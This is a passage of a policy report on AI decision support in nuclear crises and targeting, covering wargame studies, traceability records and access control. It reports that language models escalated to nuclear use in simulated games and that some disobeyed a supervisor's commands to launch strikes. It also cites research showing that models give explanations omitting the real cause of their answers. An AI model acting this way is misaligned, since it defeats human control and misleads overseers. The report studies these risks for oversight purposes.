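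If each side needs a day to notice a move and respond, four moves take four days, which is long enough for foreign ministers to talk. If software cuts that to an hour, all four moves fit into an afternoon. Garcia warns in *AI in military decision-making* that leaders may then feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation. Crises can also move quickly without AI. In May 2025, a conflict between India and Pakistan escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

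A crisis also makes an alarm more likely to be real. Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, an alarm has about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack tonight to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same system is about as likely to be real as false.

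A leader facing those odds may be afraid to wait, because an attack could destroy their missiles on the ground. The other side's leader can work this out and may consider firing first. The economist Thomas Schelling described this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. The cycle is harder to break when either leader has less time to question an alarm.

### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on military AI often compare this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, a trading program began selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour.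 As in the border crisis, the two sides kept reacting to each other and produced a result that nobody had chosen.

The comparison with the flash crash fails in some important ways. The futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. No authority above two hostile states can pause a war, and nobody can undo a missile strike. On the other hand, the trading programs traded without human approval, whereas decision-support software leaves each military order to a person, who may be frightened enough to stop. The flash crash is therefore a better model for autonomous weapons or cyber-attacks than for decision support, unless officers approve whatever the software proposes.

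### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed the same attack. Fighters took off, and so did President Jimmy Carter's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected any missiles. Within about six minutes they had concluded that the alarm was false. Data for simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained about the incident in a private letter to Carter.

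The officers needed only a few minutes to check the warning, but they also needed data that had not passed through the faulty computer. Three command centres had seen the same apparent attack because they all received the same data, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real.

A modern support system could have helped by comparing the display with the original sensor readings, which software can do in seconds. Labelling the simulated data so that live screens would reject them would also have helped. But a system that counted each command centre as a separate source, or a language model that summarised their reports as "three headquarters confirm a large attack", would have made the attack look more certain.

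### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missiles. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

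Petrov had only a few minutes to judge the alarm and no proof either way. He later said that he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had seen nothing. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But relations were very tense. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A report of an attack would have reached Soviet leaders who already feared one.

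Software that compared each satellite's position with the angle of the sun might have warned Petrov about reflections, but only if its designers had thought of the problem. The existing computer had checked the signal and found nothing wrong. A better display of the same satellite data would probably have made the alarm more convincing, because Petrov's main reason for doubt was his idea of how a war would start, which was not in the data.

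Combining more sources could also have made matters worse. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was then running a programme called RYaN that looked for signs of a surprise Western attack, such as lights on late at night in government offices. It also used a computer model to score the balance of power between the two sides. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad reported alarming signs they did not themselves believe, because Moscow had asked for them. If Petrov's computer had merged those reports with the satellite alarm, the five missiles might have seemed to confirm other evidence of a coming attack.

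In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people had an independent source or a reason to doubt the warning system, and just enough time to use it. Two cases that ended well are too few to show how often people would recognize a false alarm, and the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having accurate altitude data.

### Early wargames with machines

Researchers can't study nuclear war from past cases, so they use wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes a game in which people directed American, Chinese, Japanese and Korean forces equipped with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their machines. This was a single game, and Wong and colleagues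 recommend playing more scenarios. The results also apply more to machines that act on their own than to software that advises people.

In 2024, researchers began to publish studies of games in which language models made the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, with ten runs of each of three scenarios. In each run, one model played eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

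All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a game. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training once explained a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it", and nuclear strikes made up 7 per cent of its actions.

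*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used human players, unlike the study by Rivera and colleagues. The players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and each team advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, a new AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, simulating the discussions of six-person teams.

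The models resembled the experts more than many accounts of the study suggest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon find targets. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the players were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, possibly because they ranked protecting American lives above avoiding escalation.

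These results are dated, since GPT-3.5 would not be a realistic choice to advise a president in 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some of them disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes.

### Payne's nuclear-crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only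 the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. At least one side threatened all-out nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once when Gemini chose it.

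GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate was zero in the open-ended games and 75 per cent in the games with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a time limit may give different advice in a real crisis, when staff tell it that only ten minutes remain.

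The critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the game favoured aggressive players and forced sudden jumps in escalation. This objection is fair, since a model playing to win has little reason to concede, but it does not explain why the models made no concessions even when they were losing.

### Tests of newer models

The largest follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were far more common, and the combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. The combined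 rate averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States.

The answers were also inconsistent, matching across all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore get very different advice. If they compared answers, they would at least know not to rely on either.

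Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found far higher launch rates in a board game. Nine models advised a country that could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation, and were told that its leaders expected to win. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language, including GPT-5.2, which was also in the other two studies.

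| Test of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single choice in a crisis between real or unnamed states | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest with a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games (tactical weapons) |
| Payne, deadline | The same kind of contest with a time limit | Every game (tactical weapons) |
| Touchent | One move left, orders to win, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

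The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. But the rates would hardly vary this much if a model had a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons, so the instructions and the structure of the game clearly matter a great deal.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports the same pattern on a small scale. In its games, two nuclear-armed states avoided war until the researchers ordered one of them to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation, whereas *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on training texts, which contain much about threats and little about accepting defeat. Both explanations could be right. League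 and Dawson cannot separate them because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may be more restrained, but a low rate in one kind of test would be weak evidence of that.

### What simulated crises can show about advice to leaders

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that the models' behaviour is worth studying because people and AI may make future decisions together. For decision support, this is a good reason to run such games. They can show that a model's advice changes in response to a deadline, a change of language or a poorly worded goal, and staff can test for those faults before a crisis.

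The games cannot show what a president would do with the advice. A real leader has other advisers, fears for millions of lives, and can telephone the opponent or ask for another hour. In the Israeli experiments on targeting, soldiers were more reluctant to approve strikes that an AI had recommended. A leader might react similarly, or might accept a nuclear threat as a reasonable middle option because it appears on a list between doing nothing and launching missiles. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest such threats could make them seem normal. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

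### Could faster analysis give leaders more time?

Johnson argues in an earlier article that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" if they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. But the same tools could give people more time to think. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most research focuses more on the risks than on the bargaining advantages.

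A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose the American military needs 8 minutes to detect and check a launch, 5 to reach the president and 5 to carry out an order. The president then has 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts the first step to 3 minutes, the president has 17. For a missile from a nearby submarine that arrives in 15 minutes, the president would have 2 minutes instead of none. These figures are illustrative, but they show that faster analysis can give the president more time to decide, as long as officials do not use the saved minutes to launch earlier.

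Better analysis could help even more in the days before a launch. If southern software could recognise that the northern launchers in the forest had no fuel trucks with them, the southern air force might leave its bombers where they were. But software that finds hidden launchers also makes them easier to destroy, so the northern army would have more reason to fear waiting. RAND (2020) notes that states' beliefs about each other's AI can matter whether or not the capability exists. Many experts told RAND they worried that an opponent could hack a very capable system, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs.

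Leaders also have more time to decide when their weapons can survive an attack. A country whose submarines would survive can wait to see whether a reported attack is real and still retaliate. This reduces the pressure on a leader more than finishing the analysis five minutes sooner, although submarines would offer less reassurance if AI made them easier to find.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made such a commitment in some form.

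These promises are worthwhile because they rule out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but they do much less to limit decision support. A president who ordered a launch after reading a false warning, a mistaken summary and a list of options from a language model would still have made the decision personally. In 1979, a human decision to retaliate would have been consistent with these promises, even though the attack existed only in simulated data.

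The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That wording covers warning and analysis but does not specify what the human must check, so an officer who forwards a machine's assessment without looking at the sensor data is arguably still in the loop.

In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for military AI that build on the Biden–Xi principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). One of their concerns is that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the two governments only minutes to work out what has happened. Formal treaties look much less likely. New START, the last treaty limiting American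 and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Still, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than those on other nuclear or AI questions.

A promise about warning software would be hard to verify, because no state will let a rival inspect the system it uses to detect attacks. But some precautions are worth taking even if the other side cheats. A state is less likely to start a war by mistake if it keeps data from training exercises off its live screens and requires two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Each side also benefits when the other takes these steps, so the United States and China have good reason to tell each other how they prevent false alarms.

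## Traceability: what a record of the decision can and cannot do

The American military could not say whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, models and people led to a decision. It depends on provenance records, which show each piece of data's origin, date and later changes, and on audit logs, which list what users and software did and when.

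### The principles and their present status

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) defines this as meaning that "relevant personnel" should understand the technology and that auditors should be able to examine its methods, data sources and design documents. In the original proposal, in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the requirement to understand the technology applied only to "technical experts". The adopted wording can also cover the officers who use the software.

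The traceability principle mostly concerns how developers document a system. An armed force could satisfy it with a thorough manual for its image detector and still keep no record of which image an officer saw before a given strike.

NATO endorsed six principles for AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", according to Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. NATO then created a review board to help members put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022), and it still listed this work as a priority in 2024 (NATO, 2024).

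The American principles remain in force but have lost some of their standing. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) mentions neither the principles nor traceability, and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That presumably includes the principles, which come from a memorandum. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in October 2026 that the principles are still the basis of the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI.

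Few people are available to enforce that policy. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, when the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials acknowledge that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

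Congress may turn part of the principle into law. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require logs and stored records "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review" for AI that supports lethal targeting. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to decision-support software and add traceability requirements. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what information the military would have to keep.

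### A record for one target

Suppose an armed force bombs a warehouse in a port town because it believes a militia stores rockets there. In fact, a bakery has rented the building for the past year. A fairly full record of the decision might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources and dates | A: informant's report of rockets, 26 months old. B: allied agency's report of rockets, 9 days old, based on A. C: satellite image of three trucks, 3 days old |
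| Changes to the data | Software translated A and converted its street address into map coordinates |
| Model | Site classifier, version 6.2 |
| Score and threshold | Score 81. Threshold 75, which operations staff lowered from 85 last month |
| What the screen showed | Yellow box, "ammunition store, 3 sources", no dates |
| Warnings | "Source A is over 12 months old." Analyst dismissed it at 09.41 with the reason "known site" |
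| Approvals | Analyst 09.41, lawyer 09.52, commander 09.58 |
| Time each person had the file open | Analyst 48 seconds, lawyer 4 minutes, commander 31 seconds |

An investigator could learn from this record in a few minutes that the evidence for rockets comes from a single old report, because B repeats A. The record also shows that the warehouse made the list only because staff had lowered the threshold, and that the commander approved a display without dates after the analyst had dismissed the only warning about the age of the evidence.

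The investigator still would not know whether the informant had told the truth, or why the model gave a score of 81 and not 60. The lawyer may have studied the image for all four minutes or spent three of them on the telephone. "Known site" could mean that the analyst had called a colleague who saw the building last week, or just that the building had been on target lists for years. The town's business register would have shown the bakery's lease, but nobody collected the register, so the lease does not appear in the record.

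Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several reasons why users may not understand how a system produced its output. Records help most when the reason is a lack of documentation or of information about the data. They help much less when nobody can follow a model's internal workings, and they don't help people who can't read them because of secrecy rules.

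### What records make possible

Staff can use records before a strike as well as after one. If every source is dated, they can search a list of 1,000 targets in seconds for those that rest on old evidence. If the records also trace each claim to its original source, and an informant turns out to have been selling false stories, staff can find every target that depends on him, including those where his claim arrived through an allied agency.

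Commanders can also compare units. Suppose later checks find that 8 of one unit's 400 approved targets were wrong, and 24 of another's 400. With that many targets, the gap between 2 and 6 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, although the second unit may have had harder cases. If its officers also dismissed far more warnings, those dismissals would be a good place to look for the cause. With only 50 targets each, the commander could conclude almost nothing from one error against three.

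The investigation of the Vincennes disaster shows how much a log can add to an inquiry. Without the ship's data tapes, investigators might have accepted the crew's account that the airliner was descending. But the tapes could not show why the crew had got this wrong.

Records may also discourage careless approval. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A log creates that kind of accountability only if somebody uses it to check accuracy. If superiors look only at how long each file was open, officers will soon learn to leave files open while they do something else.

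### False data and automatic stops

Almost everything in the warehouse record could be accurate, including the statement that an informant reported rockets there, and the record would still support a false conclusion. Complete paperwork may even make a mistaken target look more trustworthy. If staff open the log only after a strike, it cannot prevent the strike, even if it clearly shows the mistake.

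The software could block approval when the evidence is too old, until somebody finds new evidence or gets a senior officer's permission. If it only displayed a warning, the analyst could continue anyway, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

The details of such a rule matter. Suppose the software blocks any target whose newest source is more than 90 days old. The warehouse passes because the satellite image is only three days old, even though the trucks it shows are as consistent with flour as with rockets. The rule would have to check the age of the claim that makes the building a target, counting from the original observation. The claim about rockets is 26 months old, even though an allied agency repeated it nine days ago. The software should also require new evidence before it resets the date, because otherwise a reviewer could renew the target by rereading the same file.

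A block can endanger troops under fire, who cannot wait for a fresh image of the guns shelling them. This is a good reason to let senior officers override blocks, to apply the strictest rules to fixed targets, and to count the overrides. If senior officers approve 95 of every 100 blocked targets within a minute, the block is working only as another warning.

Even a well-designed expiry rule catches only old evidence, so a lie an informant told yesterday would pass. Requiring a second source with a different origin would help, but software can enforce this only if the provenance records show when one source's information came from the other.

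### More entries than anyone can read

American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the Iran campaign. If an auditor needed half an hour for each record, reading them all would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon could staff that. But Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, and at that rate reading every record would take more than 300 people.

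Auditors can read a random sample instead. Reading 50 records a day would take about three people. If 5 per cent of all records had a serious fault, the sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one record in 1,000 had such a fault, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Sampling can therefore show that a unit is routinely careless, but it is unlikely to find the one school on a long list of genuine military sites.

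Software can search every record for faults that somebody has thought to describe, such as a dismissed warning or two sources with one origin. A language model could look for less predictable problems, such as a report that mentions flour deliveries to an ammunition store. It would miss some problems and raise false alarms, so people would still have to check what it found. They would also need to read some of the records it had passed to learn what it misses.

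### Stated reasons and actual causes

A language model can produce a convincing explanation that leaves out what determined its answer, so asking it for its reasons may not fill the gaps in a record. The readable reasoning that some models produce before they answer can have the same flaw, but it is worth keeping because a strange argument may expose a mistake. IAPS recommends that the military preserve it.

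*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what caused its answer. In one test, models were given a series of worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. They became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for choosing A. The models in that study are old, but there is no good reason to assume, without testing, that a newer model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer.

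Good records make such a test possible. Suppose the warehouse software listed the three trucks as the main reason for its score. Investigators could remove the trucks from the stored image and run the same model again. If the score fell from 81 to 40, the trucks mattered. If it fell only to 80, the stated reason was wrong or at least very incomplete. With a language model, investigators would have to repeat the test many times, because its answers can vary between runs.

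Investigators would also need the exact version of the model, which may no longer be available. The Department of War strategy calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, while an inquiry into a strike can take months. A logged version number is of limited use if the supplier has retired that version. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring suppliers to keep every version that has contributed to a strike.

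### Records that outsiders cannot see

Much of what the public knows about how AI was used in particular operations has come out by accident. In June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief submitted a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Just Security, the AI chief said in the declaration that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The press had earlier reported that Anthropic's Claude also worked on the campaign's targets. Outsiders cannot tell which model contributed to which strike, or what either one contributed.

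Agencies have legitimate reasons to keep most of these records secret, since a full record could expose an informant or reveal how to hide from a satellite. Independent auditors with security clearances could examine the records without publishing them. Guidance from the Biden administration called for evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority", but gave agencies wide discretion to waive its safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The Pentagon has since sharply reduced its work on testing weapons and assessing civilian harm, as Toh and Ayoub report, so it has fewer people who could do such audits.

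Cleared auditors would be a real improvement if they did not answer to the commanders whose decisions they examined, and if a copy of each log were stored where the unit could not edit it. They could also publish aggregate figures from which an enemy would learn very little, such as the share of approved targets whose main evidence was more than a year old.

Totals would not help the baker's family, who would want to know why the military bombed that particular warehouse. Human Rights Watch argues that states cannot meet their duty to provide a remedy to victims unless they are open about their use of AI. The military could give the family a short account without naming the informant, for example that it had relied on an old report and failed to check it.

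### Who gets the blame

Requiring a named person for every strike addresses a real worry. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), says people fear that autonomous systems could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". With decision support there is always a human decision-maker, but someone else may be to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

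One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the order to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A log of their actions alone would have made them look much more careless than one that also recorded the misleading signal from the light.

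The commander in the warehouse example approved the strike after 31 seconds. A superior had sent 110 targets and wanted them approved within the hour, which left about 33 seconds for each. The record above omits the number of targets, the deadline and the superior who set them, so the commander would look negligent to an investigator who had only that record. A fairer record would include all three, along with the names of those who lowered the threshold and left the dates off the display.

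Proposals differ on how many people to name as accountable. IAPS wants one person named for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Gillibrand's bill would also allow an "accountable chain of decision-makers", and would require the people named to have enough information and practical authority to overrule the software. Naming one person prevents everyone involved from blaming someone else, but naming a chain fits the warehouse case better, because several people could have prevented the strike and the commander had the least time to do so.

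The wording of official principles can also narrow responsibility. The Defense Innovation Board proposed that people should remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of the Pentagon's AI. The version the Pentagon adopted leaves out "outcomes". The omission makes it easier for an official to argue that following the procedure was enough, although it does not change anyone's duties under the law of war.

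*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that stresses "ultimate human responsibility" while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Just Security, the bill defines that responsibility to include being able to supervise and stop the use of force and to understand its context. A commander with 33 seconds per target is poorly placed to meet that standard.

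Records can also be harder to learn from if they are used to punish people. Officers who expect every log to end in a disciplinary hearing may write vaguer reasons or settle difficult questions by telephone. To address a similar problem, American aviation lets pilots report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator generally does not use those reports against them. Both chambers' defence bills would create systems for reporting failures of military AI. A strike that kills civilians needs a proper investigation, but the military could offer confidentiality to an analyst who reports that a bakery was nearly bombed.

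## Access rules: who may see the data and use the system

Access rules determine who may see which data or use which tool, and for what purpose. They can prevent a clerk from opening an informant's file, whereas a log can only show that the clerk opened it.

### Rules on data, tools and purpose

The oldest rules cover data. American agencies mark documents Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by how much damage a leak would do, and readers need a security clearance at the same level or higher. They must also need the information for their work, a condition called need-to-know. Agencies put especially sensitive material, such as one informant's reports, in a compartment that only named people may open.

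Software enforces these rules in two main ways. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) explains that under role-based access control, an organisation gives permissions to roles, such as "targeting analyst", and each person gets the permissions of their role. Under attribute-based control, the software decides access by comparing details of the user with details of the document. For example, an American officer with a Secret clearance who works on the northern sector could open a Secret report about that sector, but not one about the south. This method fits need-to-know more closely, but only if somebody updates officers' details whenever they change post.

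Rules on tools limit what people can do with the software. A unit might let every analyst search the map, let only trained staff nominate targets, and stop anyone from approving a target they nominated. It should also restrict who can lower a model's threshold, since doing so can add thousands of names to a list. New staff have often waited weeks for permissions. The Department of War says its new automated process grants access within hours, removes it as soon as a person leaves, and keeps a permanent record of each change.

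Rules about what users may use the data and system for come from the law or from the supplier. American law, for example, restricts how intelligence agencies may collect and search information about Americans. These rules are hard to enforce with software because the same search can be proper or improper depending on the reason for it. An officer who looks up where a phone was last night may be trying to find a hostage or tracking a former wife. The system can require the officer to type a reason, but that mainly helps an auditor who later discovers that the reason was false.

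### How a permission check works with a language model

Suppose a major is planning strikes on a militia and asks a language model what an old sawmill is used for. She is American, has a Secret clearance and works on the northern sector. Her headquarters holds five relevant documents.

| Document | Marking | Content | Can she read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite report | Secret | Trucks arrive at night | Yes |
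| Allied agency's report | Secret, shared with Americans | A militia commander visited in March | Yes |
| Patrol report | Secret, northern sector | Armed men stood at the gate | Yes |
| Supply study | Secret, southern sector | The militia has moved its stores south | No |
| Informant's report | Top Secret, compartment | Displaced families have slept there since June | No |

When staff load a document, the software splits it into passages and copies the document's markings to each one. When the major logs in, the system looks up her clearance, nationality and post. It searches only the passages she may read, and the model answers from the closest matches. The software then marks the answer with the highest classification among those matches, in this case Secret, and logs the exchange.

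Some systems search everything first and remove the forbidden passages afterwards. If such a system finds the 20 closest passages and the major is allowed to read only six of them, the model has to answer from those six, even if a permitted passage in 21st place would have helped.

Either design is much safer than giving the model every document and telling it to keep some of them secret. Conventional software applies a permission rule the same way every time, but a language model may not. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's internal processing towards what the user is allowed to know, which cut violations by up to 86.5 per cent. Even at best, about 14 of every 100 violations would remain, which is too many when a leak could kill an informant.

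Filters can also fail if the software loses a marking when it splits a document, or if the search tool runs with an administrator's permissions instead of the user's.

### What a summary can reveal

A filter checks documents or parts of them, but *Permit* (2026) points out that a model can combine what it receives or infer what the filter withheld. Suppose an air base has ordered 40 extra breakfasts for Thursday, asked for two interpreters who speak a neighbouring country's language, and closed its access road on Wednesday night. Any clerk on the base may read all three notices. A model that combines them might show the clerk that a raid across the border will probably leave early on Thursday. The clerk could have worked this out alone, but only after finding those notices among thousands.

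The answer about the raid is more sensitive than any of its sources, so copying the highest marking among them is not enough. Somebody has to assess the answer itself, or the software has to limit what it combines. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such protections commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at searching.

A summary can also expose a source without mentioning it. A general cleared to see an intercepted call might receive a summary saying that a militia's commander will visit a farm on Tuesday. If the general forwards the summary and the militia obtains it, the commander may realize that his call was intercepted, because he mentioned the farm in only one call. Intelligence agencies therefore write a second version that is safe to share. A model could draft that version, but someone who knows the source should check it.

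### The Army's memo on its command prototype

In September 2025 the US Army found that a prototype of its new battlefield network lacked basic controls of this kind. The network, Next Generation Command and Control, is meant to feed all its applications from a common source of data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) says the Army tentatively plans to have it in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

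BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user of the Army's prototype could open all its applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what they did. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo on 5 September, "We cannot control who sees what." The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli advised treating the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

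On that prototype, the major could have read the informant's report about the families in the sawmill, but so could anyone else with an account, including a user secretly working for the militia.

Chiulli also described a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, Pomerleau reported in the trade publication Breaking Defense (*Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

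Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which does not address the complaint about permissions across the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of the process of finding and reducing such risks. The Army worked with the developer on the fixes, according to Collins (2025). Garciga said they had solved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

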